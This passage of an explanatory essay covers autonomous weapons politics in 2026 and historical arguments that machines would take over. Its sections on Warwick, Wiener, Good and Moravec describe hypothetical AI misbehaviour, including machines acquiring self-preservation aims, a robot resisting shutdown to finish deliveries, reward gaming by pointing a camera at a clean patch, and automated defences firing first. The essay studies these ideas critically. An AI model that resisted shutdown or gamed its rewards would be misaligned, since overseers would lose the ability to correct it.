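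Other companies never made the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, displayed one with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in 2021, a year before the letter. Foundation Future Industries, a start-up founded after the letter, wants to put humanoid robots into combat. Common Dreams, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company was in talks in November 2026 to supply the Israeli army with up to 1,000 of its Phantom MK-1 robots for operations in Gaza's tunnels, which could include fighting. Mike LeBlanc, the company's co-founder and president, said he had "no question of the morality of building a 'Terminator'". He argued that a robot could spare a soldier from kicking in a door without knowing whether a gunman was behind it.

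The talks show that the letter left a gap in the market. A start-up with few civilian customers can offer to do the weapons work that companies with many can afford to refuse. But the talks are not a sale, and they are no evidence that the robots would be any good at fighting in a tunnel.

If the letter has slowed the development of armed robots at all, it has probably done so through Boston Dynamics. The company spent decades learning how to make machines walk, which makes it more like a scarce specialist than a student. A rival may need years to solve the same problems, but it can shorten that time by hiring people the signatories trained, which the letter does not prevent.

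### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

The most expensive refusal so far came from Anthropic, an American AI company that was eager to work for the armed forces, and it concerned software that could direct weapons. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first of its kind on the US government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

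Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). He wrote that Claude already helped with operational planning and cyber operations, and that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He thought current AI was too unreliable to run them and had offered to help the Pentagon improve it, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His position was a very narrow selective refusal, quite unlike Kuipers's testimony against war.

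Amodei also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move smoothly to another provider. Someone trying to stop the work would not have made that offer, since it makes the refuser as easy to replace as possible. The Pentagon had alternatives in any case, as Elon Musk's company xAI had already signed an agreement with it.

The Pentagon may not have had in mind any machine that Anthropic's limits would have prevented. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude. Much of the dispute was therefore about who should set the limits.

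Talks collapsed at the end of February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026).

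OpenAI says it kept both of Anthropic's limits and added one on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is less absolute. It permits use for "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons bars the system from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

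As practical safeguards, OpenAI also keeps its models in the cloud, runs its own filters on their use, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but less so for one that stays connected and could take instructions from a distant server. The company adds that the contract refers to weapons policy as it stands today, so the standards would still apply if the government relaxed the policy later.

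The agreement caused a public backlash. The Next Web reported a surge of people deleting ChatGPT, Kalinowski resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "definitely rushed". On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had complained about that kind of data in his statement, because the government can buy it without a warrant. Anthropic's refusal and the backlash probably helped put a stronger limit on surveillance into a competitor's contract. OpenAI announced no similar change to the weapons clause.

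Anthropic says the supply-chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

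The Washington court's reasoning could affect any supplier that wants to set limits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most companies that sell AI. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

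Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing and warned that AI developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, this refusal may discourage the next one, because a company considering the same stand now knows that it could lose far more than the contract.

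The same officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that OpenAI and xAI have not fully replaced what Anthropic could offer. The military also kept using Claude at first. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) lists it among the tools the Pentagon has used in the war against Iran. Anthropic had never asked the Pentagon to keep Claude out of wars. There is no public evidence that its refusal cancelled, delayed or altered an autonomous weapon.

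### When a university refuses for everyone

A professor who refuses a military grant does not stop a colleague from taking it, but a university rule can. In 1986 the University of Bremen adopted a civil clause, which commits it to civilian research, and dozens of German universities now have one. The wording often leaves room for dual use, so a university may have to decide whether a robot that maps rubble is meant for rescue or for military scouting.

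Even a strict rule applies only to the institution that adopts it. SCHAFT, a start-up whose founders reportedly left the University of Tokyo to take DARPA money, won DARPA's robotics trials in 2013, so DARPA still got the robot. A rule has more effect when the researchers need something that only the university can provide, such as an expensive test site, or when most comparable universities have the same rule.

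Governments can also overrule a university. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law prohibiting civil clauses at its public universities, on the grounds that the German armed forces need their research. A university's own ethics panel can be overruled too, as TU Dresden's was in May 2026. A panel that can only advise may delay a project and make its managers explain themselves, but it cannot stop them if they are determined to go ahead.

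Britain has been building closer ties between universities and defence. The government announced a Defence Universities Alliance in its 2025 defence industrial strategy, and the scheme has been taking shape in 2026. If membership brings research money and jobs for graduates, staying out will hurt a university's students as well as its professors. The university will also have trouble affecting what gets built, because member universities can do the work instead.

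### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

A treaty could solve the problem of the five specialists by binding all of them at once, and roboticists helped start the effort to get one. Noel Sharkey, the critic of Arkin's ethical governor, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

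More than a decade later, the campaign has broad diplomatic support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. In September, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed on a proposed definition and framework, although the United States and Russia had pushed to weaken some of the requirements, including human review of AI-generated targets. An explicit reference to ethical considerations was also dropped from the text.

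The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. On the last night, delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

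One of the disputed words was "negotiate". The conference's president said some delegations objected to it, so participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the result as a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A mandate to negotiate a binding treaty would have committed governments to writing law. Under the agreed mandate, the experts will draft a text and then recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol or non-binding rules.

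Nakamitsu called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. Governments had spent years discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing to produce an instrument, so a deadline is progress. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. Any one of them could block the word "negotiate" in 2026, and any one can just as easily block a protocol in 2028.

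For this reason, some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, like the one that produced the 1997 landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join that treaty, but the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, even among countries outside it. A treaty can therefore change what countries make and sell without binding every large producer. However, it can lose members when countries feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

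An autonomous weapon would also be harder to police than a mine. Inspectors can recognise a mine by looking at it, but they can't see whether a drone's software makes it wait for an operator's approval before attacking. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which published the researchers' 2015 letter, said that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or make autonomous weapons. A treaty could oblige governments to control the sale of parts and prosecute the makers, but it would not stop everyone who can build such a weapon.

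The Geneva decision does not require any country to withdraw, redesign or stop buying a weapon. By the time the experts deliver their text, armed forces may have many more drones like the ones Russia has used in Ukraine.

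## Why did some roboticists predict that machines would take over?

Besides warning about weapons, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, predicted in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that machines would become more intelligent than people and rule the world. Cybernetics, which Wiener had named, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Warwick's laboratory was best known for the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled robots that learned not to bump into walls. He acknowledged that they were nowhere near challenging humans, so his prediction depended mostly on an argument about why humans dominate the earth. Parts of that argument were more than a century old.

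### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He observed that machines were improving far faster than animals. People were in effect breeding machines by keeping the useful ones, and were giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day serve them as intellect serves humans. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat humans kindly because they would need people to build and repair them.

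Butler then proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, humans were already enslaved. The letter is at least partly a joke, but its ending describes a real danger, that people could lose control of machines by depending on them.

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, referred to Butler in one of two talks on intelligent machines in 1951. He said that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He added that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In the other talk, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and considered turning off the power at strategic moments. Scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant these remarks.

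Norbert Wiener certainly took the idea seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence was a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces each side had lost, and changed the weights after reviewing which past games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

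Wiener also worried about speed. People can in principle understand any machine they build, but they may not do so until it has finished its task, and so might learn too late that they should have turned it off. His example was an automated factory that maximises its output of bottles and bankrupts its owner before the owner realises that nobody is buying them.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason to expect sudden change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough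 to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Warwick's argument

Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, summarised his case in a newspaper article published the day after the book came out. With some details from the book, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent species.
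2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
3. Companies and armed forces gain an advantage from intelligent machines, so they will keep building them and giving them more to decide.
4. Machines that learn may acquire aims that nobody gave them, such as keeping themselves running.
5. So humans will lose their dominant position to machines.

The conclusion requires two further assumptions. The first is that whatever is most intelligent will dominate, which is a stronger claim than that intelligence made humans dominant. The second is that humans will be unable to switch the machines off. Warwick defends the second with the example of the Internet, which he considers impossible to switch off because it is too big and people depend on it too much. He adds that an army that turned off its automated defences would be at its enemy's mercy.

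Warwick described life after a machine takeover in a chapter of the book's 1998 edition called "In the Year 2050". Fehlinger (1999), a reader, typed out part of it for an online mailing list. In that excerpt, machines castrate human labourers, keep them in camps and work them almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12. Most labourers are worn out by 28, and the machines burn them.

Butler and Warwick both reason from how people treat animals, but Butler has pets in mind and Warwick has livestock. The analogy doesn't show which of them is right, or why machines far more capable than people would want human labourers at all. Warwick suggests that humans would be useful on rough ground and in awkward spaces, but machines as clever as the ones he predicts could presumably design a robot for that.

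### Does the most intelligent species always win?

Warwick points out that many animals are stronger or faster than people. This suggests that strength and speed did not put humans in charge, but it doesn't show that individual brainpower did. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist in Dublin, gave another explanation in his talk *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts (Humphrys, 2000). He suggested that people are not especially intelligent on their own, and that most of their intelligence is in their culture, books and machines, and in other people. He expected this to hold machines back, because they would have to develop a culture on a planet already full of humans.

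Humphrys's explanation fits the fact that people had modern brains long before they built cities. But the advantage it describes may not protect humans for long, because machines can share what they learn more easily than people can. One of Warwick's robots learned to move around its enclosure in Reading and then trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the Internet, according to Salon's *Professor cyborg*. Machines can also learn from the books that humans have written.

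Warwick writes that if someone were born with 1,000 times the normal human brainpower, the rest of us could drop that person in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. He evidently accepts that superior intelligence is not enough to dominate when everyone else has the power. In *Kevin Warwick*, an undated interview with the writer Roy Christopher, he attributed human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". The argument that machines will take over therefore depends heavily on whether people will give them that power.

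Warwick's definition of intelligence hides some of this difficulty. Andrew (1999), reviewing the 1998 edition in *In the Mind of the Machine*, noticed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate. That definition makes it trivially true that the most intelligent species dominates, but the claim that machines can become more intelligent than humans then means that they can become more dominant, which is what Warwick set out to prove. If intelligence is defined in a more ordinary way, such as skill at solving problems, it is much easier to believe that machines will surpass people, but dominance no longer follows automatically.

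Critics also pointed out that the cleverest people seldom rule. According to Grigg's (1999) summary, Thomas Donaldson, who reviewed the book for a cryonics magazine, gave the example of educated Greek slaves who served Roman masters and never rebelled. Wiener had used the same example to make the opposite point. He thought a clever Greek must often have controlled what a less intelligent master did, because a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. Neither cites a historical case. Wiener's version is more worrying when applied to machines, because a master who relies on a slave's advice may not notice that he has stopped making the decisions.

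Donaldson's example is also weak because Greeks and Romans belonged to the same species. The cleverest human is only slightly more capable than other humans, who can usually stop him by acting together. Chimpanzees cannot stop humans that way. Warwick was predicting a difference like the one between humans and chimpanzees, and nobody knows how large a difference in intelligence has to be before numbers and weapons no longer make up for it.

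Andrew had a better objection. Warwick compares a network of machines that can grow indefinitely with a brain that cannot. But if some machines rebelled, humans would have other machines on their side, which makes a takeover look much less likely. This objection assumes that the other machines would keep working for humans. If every copy of a system had the same fault, humans might lose that help when they needed it.

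### Can machines surpass people, and will people let them?

In 1997 many readers would have rejected Warwick's claim that machines can become more intelligent than humans. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding involves something no computer can reproduce. Warwick replied that machines did not have to think as humans do, or be conscious in the same way, to outperform them. His reply is sound, because a takeover would depend on what machines can do, not on what they experience. By 2026 software could do many kinds of mathematics, programming and written analysis better than most people, so Warwick's claim is far more credible than it was in 1997.

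The claim about commercial and military incentives has also held up well. Andrew thought the greatest threat in the book came from networks that trade on the stock market, because their owners let them act without human checks so they can act faster. Armed forces have similar reasons to make decisions faster, as the use of Maven in Iran illustrates.

But a buyer also wants a machine that does as it is told. A bank would not knowingly keep a trading program that pursued its own ends, however clever it was. Donaldson suggested that designers could make machines consult people about anything outside their assigned tasks. This would work for a hospital robot that can wait for an answer, but it would be harder in trading or war, where a competitor who doesn't stop to ask may win. The incentives therefore suggest that people will delegate more and more decisions, but they don't show that people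 will be unable to take them back.

Humphrys doubted that people would be so passive. He noted that Warwick imagines a totalitarian society without explaining where it comes from, and asked whether people would give up freedom and democracy just because a new technology exists. Warwick might answer that people could lose them without deciding to. Each step in automating a bank or an air-defence system can look sensible, and voters may never get to choose between keeping control and losing it. Humphrys's question is still fair, because Warwick describes few of the steps that would lead from useful machines to labour camps.

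### From learning to hostile aims

Warwick told Salon that it was "a complete load of rubbish" to believe that humans can always determine what machines will do. He was right about that, and his robots were a modest example. He then needed to show that an unpredictable machine might turn against people, which is much harder. A machine can learn in several ways that his argument runs together:

- It may find a new way to achieve the aim it already has. The Seven Dwarfs learned to avoid walls, and Wiener's draughts program learned to win. Nobody programmed the exact moves, but the program did not start to want anything other than winning at draughts.
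- It may come to pursue an aim its designers did not intend. A robot that gets a reward when its camera sees a clean floor might learn to point the camera at the one clean patch.
- It may pursue an aim that conflicts with human survival or freedom, and be capable enough to achieve it.

Warwick's robots are evidence only of the first. His argument that machines would have hostile aims relied mainly on self-preservation, which designers might build into a machine or which might evolve. Andrew mentions cruise missiles as machines likely to have some regard for their own survival, since a missile is useless if the enemy shoots it down. The usual reply is that the desire to survive comes from biological evolution, not intelligence. Donaldson, for example, said that desire does not come automatically with intelligence. Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime's *Just Another Artifact* likewise called selfish,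 ambitious machines an "exaggerated fear" and argued that computers magnify human mistakes in the same way as levers and pulleys.

The reply works against a machine that wants to live for its own sake, but less well against one with a job to finish, because it cannot do so once switched off. If designers rewarded a delivery robot only for deliveries, it could resist being switched off without any fear of death. They could also reward it for stopping when told to, so resistance is not inevitable.

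Wiener's bottle factory is an even simpler case because the machine needs no new aim. The factory does exactly what its owner asked, and he is ruined because he asked for the wrong thing and noticed too late. Wiener applied the same reasoning to war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. His warning is more convincing than Warwick's because it requires only a badly specified goal and a slow human response, both of which are common.

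The bottle factory is still far from a takeover, because its owner can shut it down. Andrew thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in imagining a deliberate takeover soon, but he considered the book timely because intelligent machines could hasten other disasters that people bring on themselves.

### Moravec's heirs and de Garis's war

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected machines to replace humans and largely welcomed the prospect. As a student, he worked on a camera-guided cart that in 1979 took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, built in its image and likely to carry its culture into space.

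Moravec based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, handles about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computer prices and estimated that a cheap machine would reach that speed in the 2020s.

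The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram as the retina, and that programmers had found an efficient way to detect edges. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an error of a factor of ten shifts the predicted date by only about five years. A more serious problem is that a fast enough computer still needs the right program, and the price of chips can't be used to predict when somebody will write it.

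Moravec's argument also doesn't require robots to become hostile, which is the weakest part of Warwick's. In his scenario, robots do every job better and more cheaply than people, companies that use them beat companies that don't, and humans retire on taxes from robot industries. People would then have delegated all work to robots, and whether they stay in control depends on whether they can keep taxing and regulating an economy that runs without their labor.

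Moravec saw the machines as heirs, so he could accept that people might eventually become unimportant, much as parents accept that their children will outlive them. People who care about humanity itself, and not just its inventions and ideas, have no reason to share his optimism. Parents also usually expect their children to love them, and machines might not love people.

Hugo de Garis, who worked in Japan on artificial brains made of evolved neural networks, expected humans to fight each other before any machine took over. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called godlike machines *artilects* (artificial intellects). He predicted a war between *Cosmists*, who would want to build artilects, and *Terrans*, who would want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate humanity. Each side would believe it was defending something worth more than billions of lives. He extrapolated from the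 rising death tolls of past wars that billions would die, probably in the second half of this century. De Garis described himself as torn between the two sides.

One strength of his argument is that it treats building such machines as a choice that people may resist, which Warwick's largely does not. But he gives little reason to expect two sides of comparable strength that cannot compromise. Governments have negotiated limits even on technologies that each considered a threat to its existence, including nuclear weapons. Death tolls are also a poor basis for a forecast, because a few enormous wars determine the trend.

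### The attack on the Christmas lectures

In December 2000 Warwick gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a famous series for young people. Colton (2000) objected in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, written on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers. He wrote that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions and that giving him such a platform endangered the public's perception of science. He compared Warwick and Penrose to astrologers for using computer science to foretell the future.

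Colton also accused Warwick of exaggerating his own experiments. Warwick had called himself a cyborg after a doctor put a chip under his skin, and Colton wrote that a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect. *Waking up to Warwick* (2000), published by The Register, a technology site that regularly ridiculed Warwick, quoted an anonymous Reading graduate who was removing "cybernetics" from his CV. An interviewer had read some of Warwick's books and dismissed the graduate's degree as fiction.

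Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite children about science. The Royal Institution's director of operations said it had received 28 complaints, several remarkably similar, and that part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin", according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Susan Greenfield, who headed the institution, told complainants that lecturers normally spoke on topics outside their own research, as she had done. Ralph Rayner, who had taken his son to all the lectures, wrote to the same newspaper that they were balanced and not sensationalist.

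Most of these attacks concerned Warwick's publicity and his standing as an expert, and did not address his argument. An exaggerated claim about a chip is a good reason to check his other claims, but it is not evidence that machines will stay less intelligent than people. Colton's appeal to majority opinion is more relevant, although he cited no survey. He also said that his society discouraged people like Warwick by refraining from long-term predictions. Such restraint is prudent for a scientist, but it means the committee offered no forecast to compare with Warwick's.

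John Durant, who reviewed *March of the Machines* for the New Statesman, asked why Warwick went on building intelligent robots if he believed what he wrote. Warwick told Christopher that the dangers lay in commercial and military work, and that academics generally published openly. But armies and companies can read open publications, as Potter recognised of his own work. Warwick also answered that humans could keep up with machines by linking their brains to computers.

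### Rodney Brooks on predictions

Rodney Brooks had more standing than most critics because he had built successful robots. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Warwick told Christopher that he liked some of Brooks's robots. The description of Brooks's 2018 Oxford lecture, *Steps Towards Super Intelligence*, dismissed "the Hollywood scenarios that the press and some academics love to talk about".

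Brooks explained his objections in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review on seven mistakes in predicting AI. He criticized predictions in general rather than Warwick's book, but at least three of the mistakes are relevant to it.

People often judge a machine's general competence from its performance at one task. If a person can recognise a photograph of people playing Frisbee, we assume that they also know what a Frisbee is for and roughly how far someone can throw it. Brooks warned that a program that labels the photograph correctly might be unable to answer such questions. Warwick similarly extrapolated from robots that learn to avoid walls to robots that plan and rule. This criticism was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because by 2026 a single AI system could both label the photograph and answer the questions about Frisbees. But performance at one task is still a poor guide to general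 competence, especially in the physical world.

Brooks also warned against extending exponential trends. An iPod's storage grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and would have reached absurd figures after a few more years at that pace. Growth stopped because customers had no use for more. The warning applies to predictions like Moravec's, though demand for computing power has so far been much harder to satisfy than demand for music storage.

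For the question of takeover, Brooks's most important objection is that Hollywood films show a superintelligent machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected people to meet many less capable and less dangerous machines first, and to change the technology and their rules as they went along. If he is right, Warwick's picture of defenceless humans is unrealistic.

But people adapt only to dangers they notice. A machine may seem safe only because it is weak, and people may wrongly conclude that stronger machines will be safe too. Good's intelligence explosion, if it happened, would also leave little time to adapt between one generation of machines and the next. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two colleagues answered another common objection, that it is too early to worry. They wrote that people would not simply wait if a superior alien civilisation announced that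 it would arrive in a few decades. Their comparison supports preparing for advanced AI, but it rests on the assumption that comparable AI is coming, which is part of what Brooks disputes.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

A forecast of what machines will be able to do can be checked once its date arrives, provided that its meaning is clear. "The brain power of a cat" is not very clear, since computers already outperform cats at some tasks, such as chess. A reasonable test is whether any robot can do most of what a cat does, such as finding its way around a strange neighbourhood, catching food and avoiding danger. Alan Winfield (2007), a British roboticist, judged that robots were still at about the level of insects five years after the date Warwick had forecast for cat-level machines. Robot dogs can now run and climb stairs, but none could survive on its own as a stray cat does.

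The publisher's descriptions of Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) also varied. One suggested that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 10 years, while another gave a range of 10 to 50 years. Authors don't always write such descriptions, so what Warwick told Salon in 1999 is better evidence of what he expected.

| Forecast | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick's book description (1997): robots with the brain power of cats | 2002 | Missed |
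| Warwick's book description (1997): robots more intelligent than humans | 2007–2047 | Missed at the early end; otherwise still open |
| Warwick (1999): computer brains about as powerful as human ones | 2019–2029 | Partly met: ahead of most people at many intellectual tasks, behind at many physical ones |
| Moravec (1988): a supercomputer with the brain's computing power, then put at 10 trillion operations a second | 2010 | Met early for speed, but no human-level program ran on it |
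| Moravec (1999): general household robots with lizard-like abilities | 2010 | Missed; robot vacuum cleaners did one chore |
| Moravec (1999): mouse-like robots that learn on the job | 2020 | Missed as a common product; laboratories had robots that learned |
| Moravec (1999): robots with human-level intelligence | 2040 | Not yet due |
| De Garis (1996): an artificial brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | Missed by his project |
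| Warwick (1998): machines rule and humans labour in camps | 2050 | Not yet due |
| De Garis (2005): a war over artilects | Late this century | Not yet due |

Moravec's forecasts of computing speed did well, but most of the forecasts about robots were too early. Warwick and Moravec both expected machines to match insects or lizards first, then cats or monkeys, and finally humans. Machines instead became good at mathematics and conversation before any robot could match a cat. Moravec kept to the animal sequence even though he had identified the reason for this in 1988, when he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

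The sceptics' predictions have not all been better. Humphrys expected animal-level AI in the early twenty-first century and wondered whether there would be a robotic chimpanzee by 2100. That still looks reasonable for robots, but he did not anticipate how quickly software would master language. In 2018 Brooks forecast that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and he has not yet been proved wrong.

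This record does not show whether the takeover predictions themselves were right. Warwick told Sharon Marshall of the magazine Computing that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050. Because he said "could", he would not strictly be wrong if humans were still in charge in 2050. Even his firmer statements would then have the wrong date, and a supporter could say that the takeover was merely late. A correct forecast of machine intelligence would not prove him right about takeover either, because it would not show that intelligence leads to dominance. His poor record on robots is a reason to distrust his dates, but he did better on machine intelligence, and that is a reason not to dismiss the possibility of takeover just because he raised it.

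## Does giving machines control of weapons take it away from humans?

Warwick's scenario of automated defence is more plausible than his labour camps because it doesn't require any machine to rebel. In his 1997 article, Warwick imagined two enemies, each with a system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless planes without human action. Whichever side fires first has the advantage, so an intelligent system might fire without waiting for an attack, and the war becomes "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". Either side could switch off its own machines, but the enemy's would still be running.

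The machines in this story do what their owners built them to do, which is to win. The owners still lose control, because they cannot stop the machines without risking their own survival.

But Warwick moves quickly from automatic defence to firing first. Designers can forbid a system to launch anything until it has detected an attack, and a system that only shoots down incoming missiles could hardly start a war. The danger arises if its owners give it offensive weapons and also let it judge when an attack is coming. They might do so if they feared losing those weapons to an enemy's first strike.

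The problem with the off switch is mostly timing. A country could turn its system off for repairs in a quiet year at little risk, but turning it off is most dangerous in a crisis, when people would most want to stop the machines. Both countries could turn theirs off together, but each would have to trust the other to act at the same moment. Warwick's comparison with switching off the Internet is also a little misleading, because a weapon can have settings between on and off. A crew could leave the radar running and insist on approving each launch. How much they would lose by taking back that much control depends largely on how fast the attack is.

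### A missile 20 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 20 seconds if it travels at 1,000 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Say the radar and its software need 8 seconds to track the object and classify it, and the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away to be safe from debris. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 3 seconds to get there. The time left for a decision is

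(20,000 − 3,000) ÷ missile speed − 8 − 3

which is about 46 seconds for the slower missile and 6 seconds for the faster one. The faster missile has little more than three times the speed, but it leaves less than a seventh of the time to decide, because the tracking and the interceptor's flight take just as long in both cases.

An officer with 46 seconds can study the display, ask whether any friendly aircraft are due and try the radio, but with 6 seconds she can do little more than decide whether to press the button. If ten of the faster missiles arrive together, she has less than a second for each, and requiring her approval would defeat the purpose of the defence.

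Detecting missiles earlier would give the crew more time. By the same calculation, if an aircraft carrying a radar detected the faster missile at 100 kilometres, the crew would have 86 seconds to decide. Speed forces a navy to delegate the decision to machines only when warning is short, and the warning time depends partly on how much the navy will spend on sensors.

A machine that shoots at objects flying towards a warship at 1,000 metres a second has a fairly easy task, because very few of those objects are innocent. People can also decide beforehand where and when to turn it on and what it may shoot at, so they still control the policy even though they don't decide each shot. Most attacks are not like this. A building, for example, will still be there in an hour, so a commander who wants to bomb it usually has time to ask whether it is a school.

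American planners apply the argument from speed to targeting in general, not just missile defence. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a chapter on the future, the planners write that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The argument is reasonable for a ship that has 6 seconds to respond, but much less so for an air strike that staff planned the day before.

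### Why the Patriot crews trusted the machine

Even a human who has time to veto a machine's decision may not do so. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can track, classify and engage targets largely by itself. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

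In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

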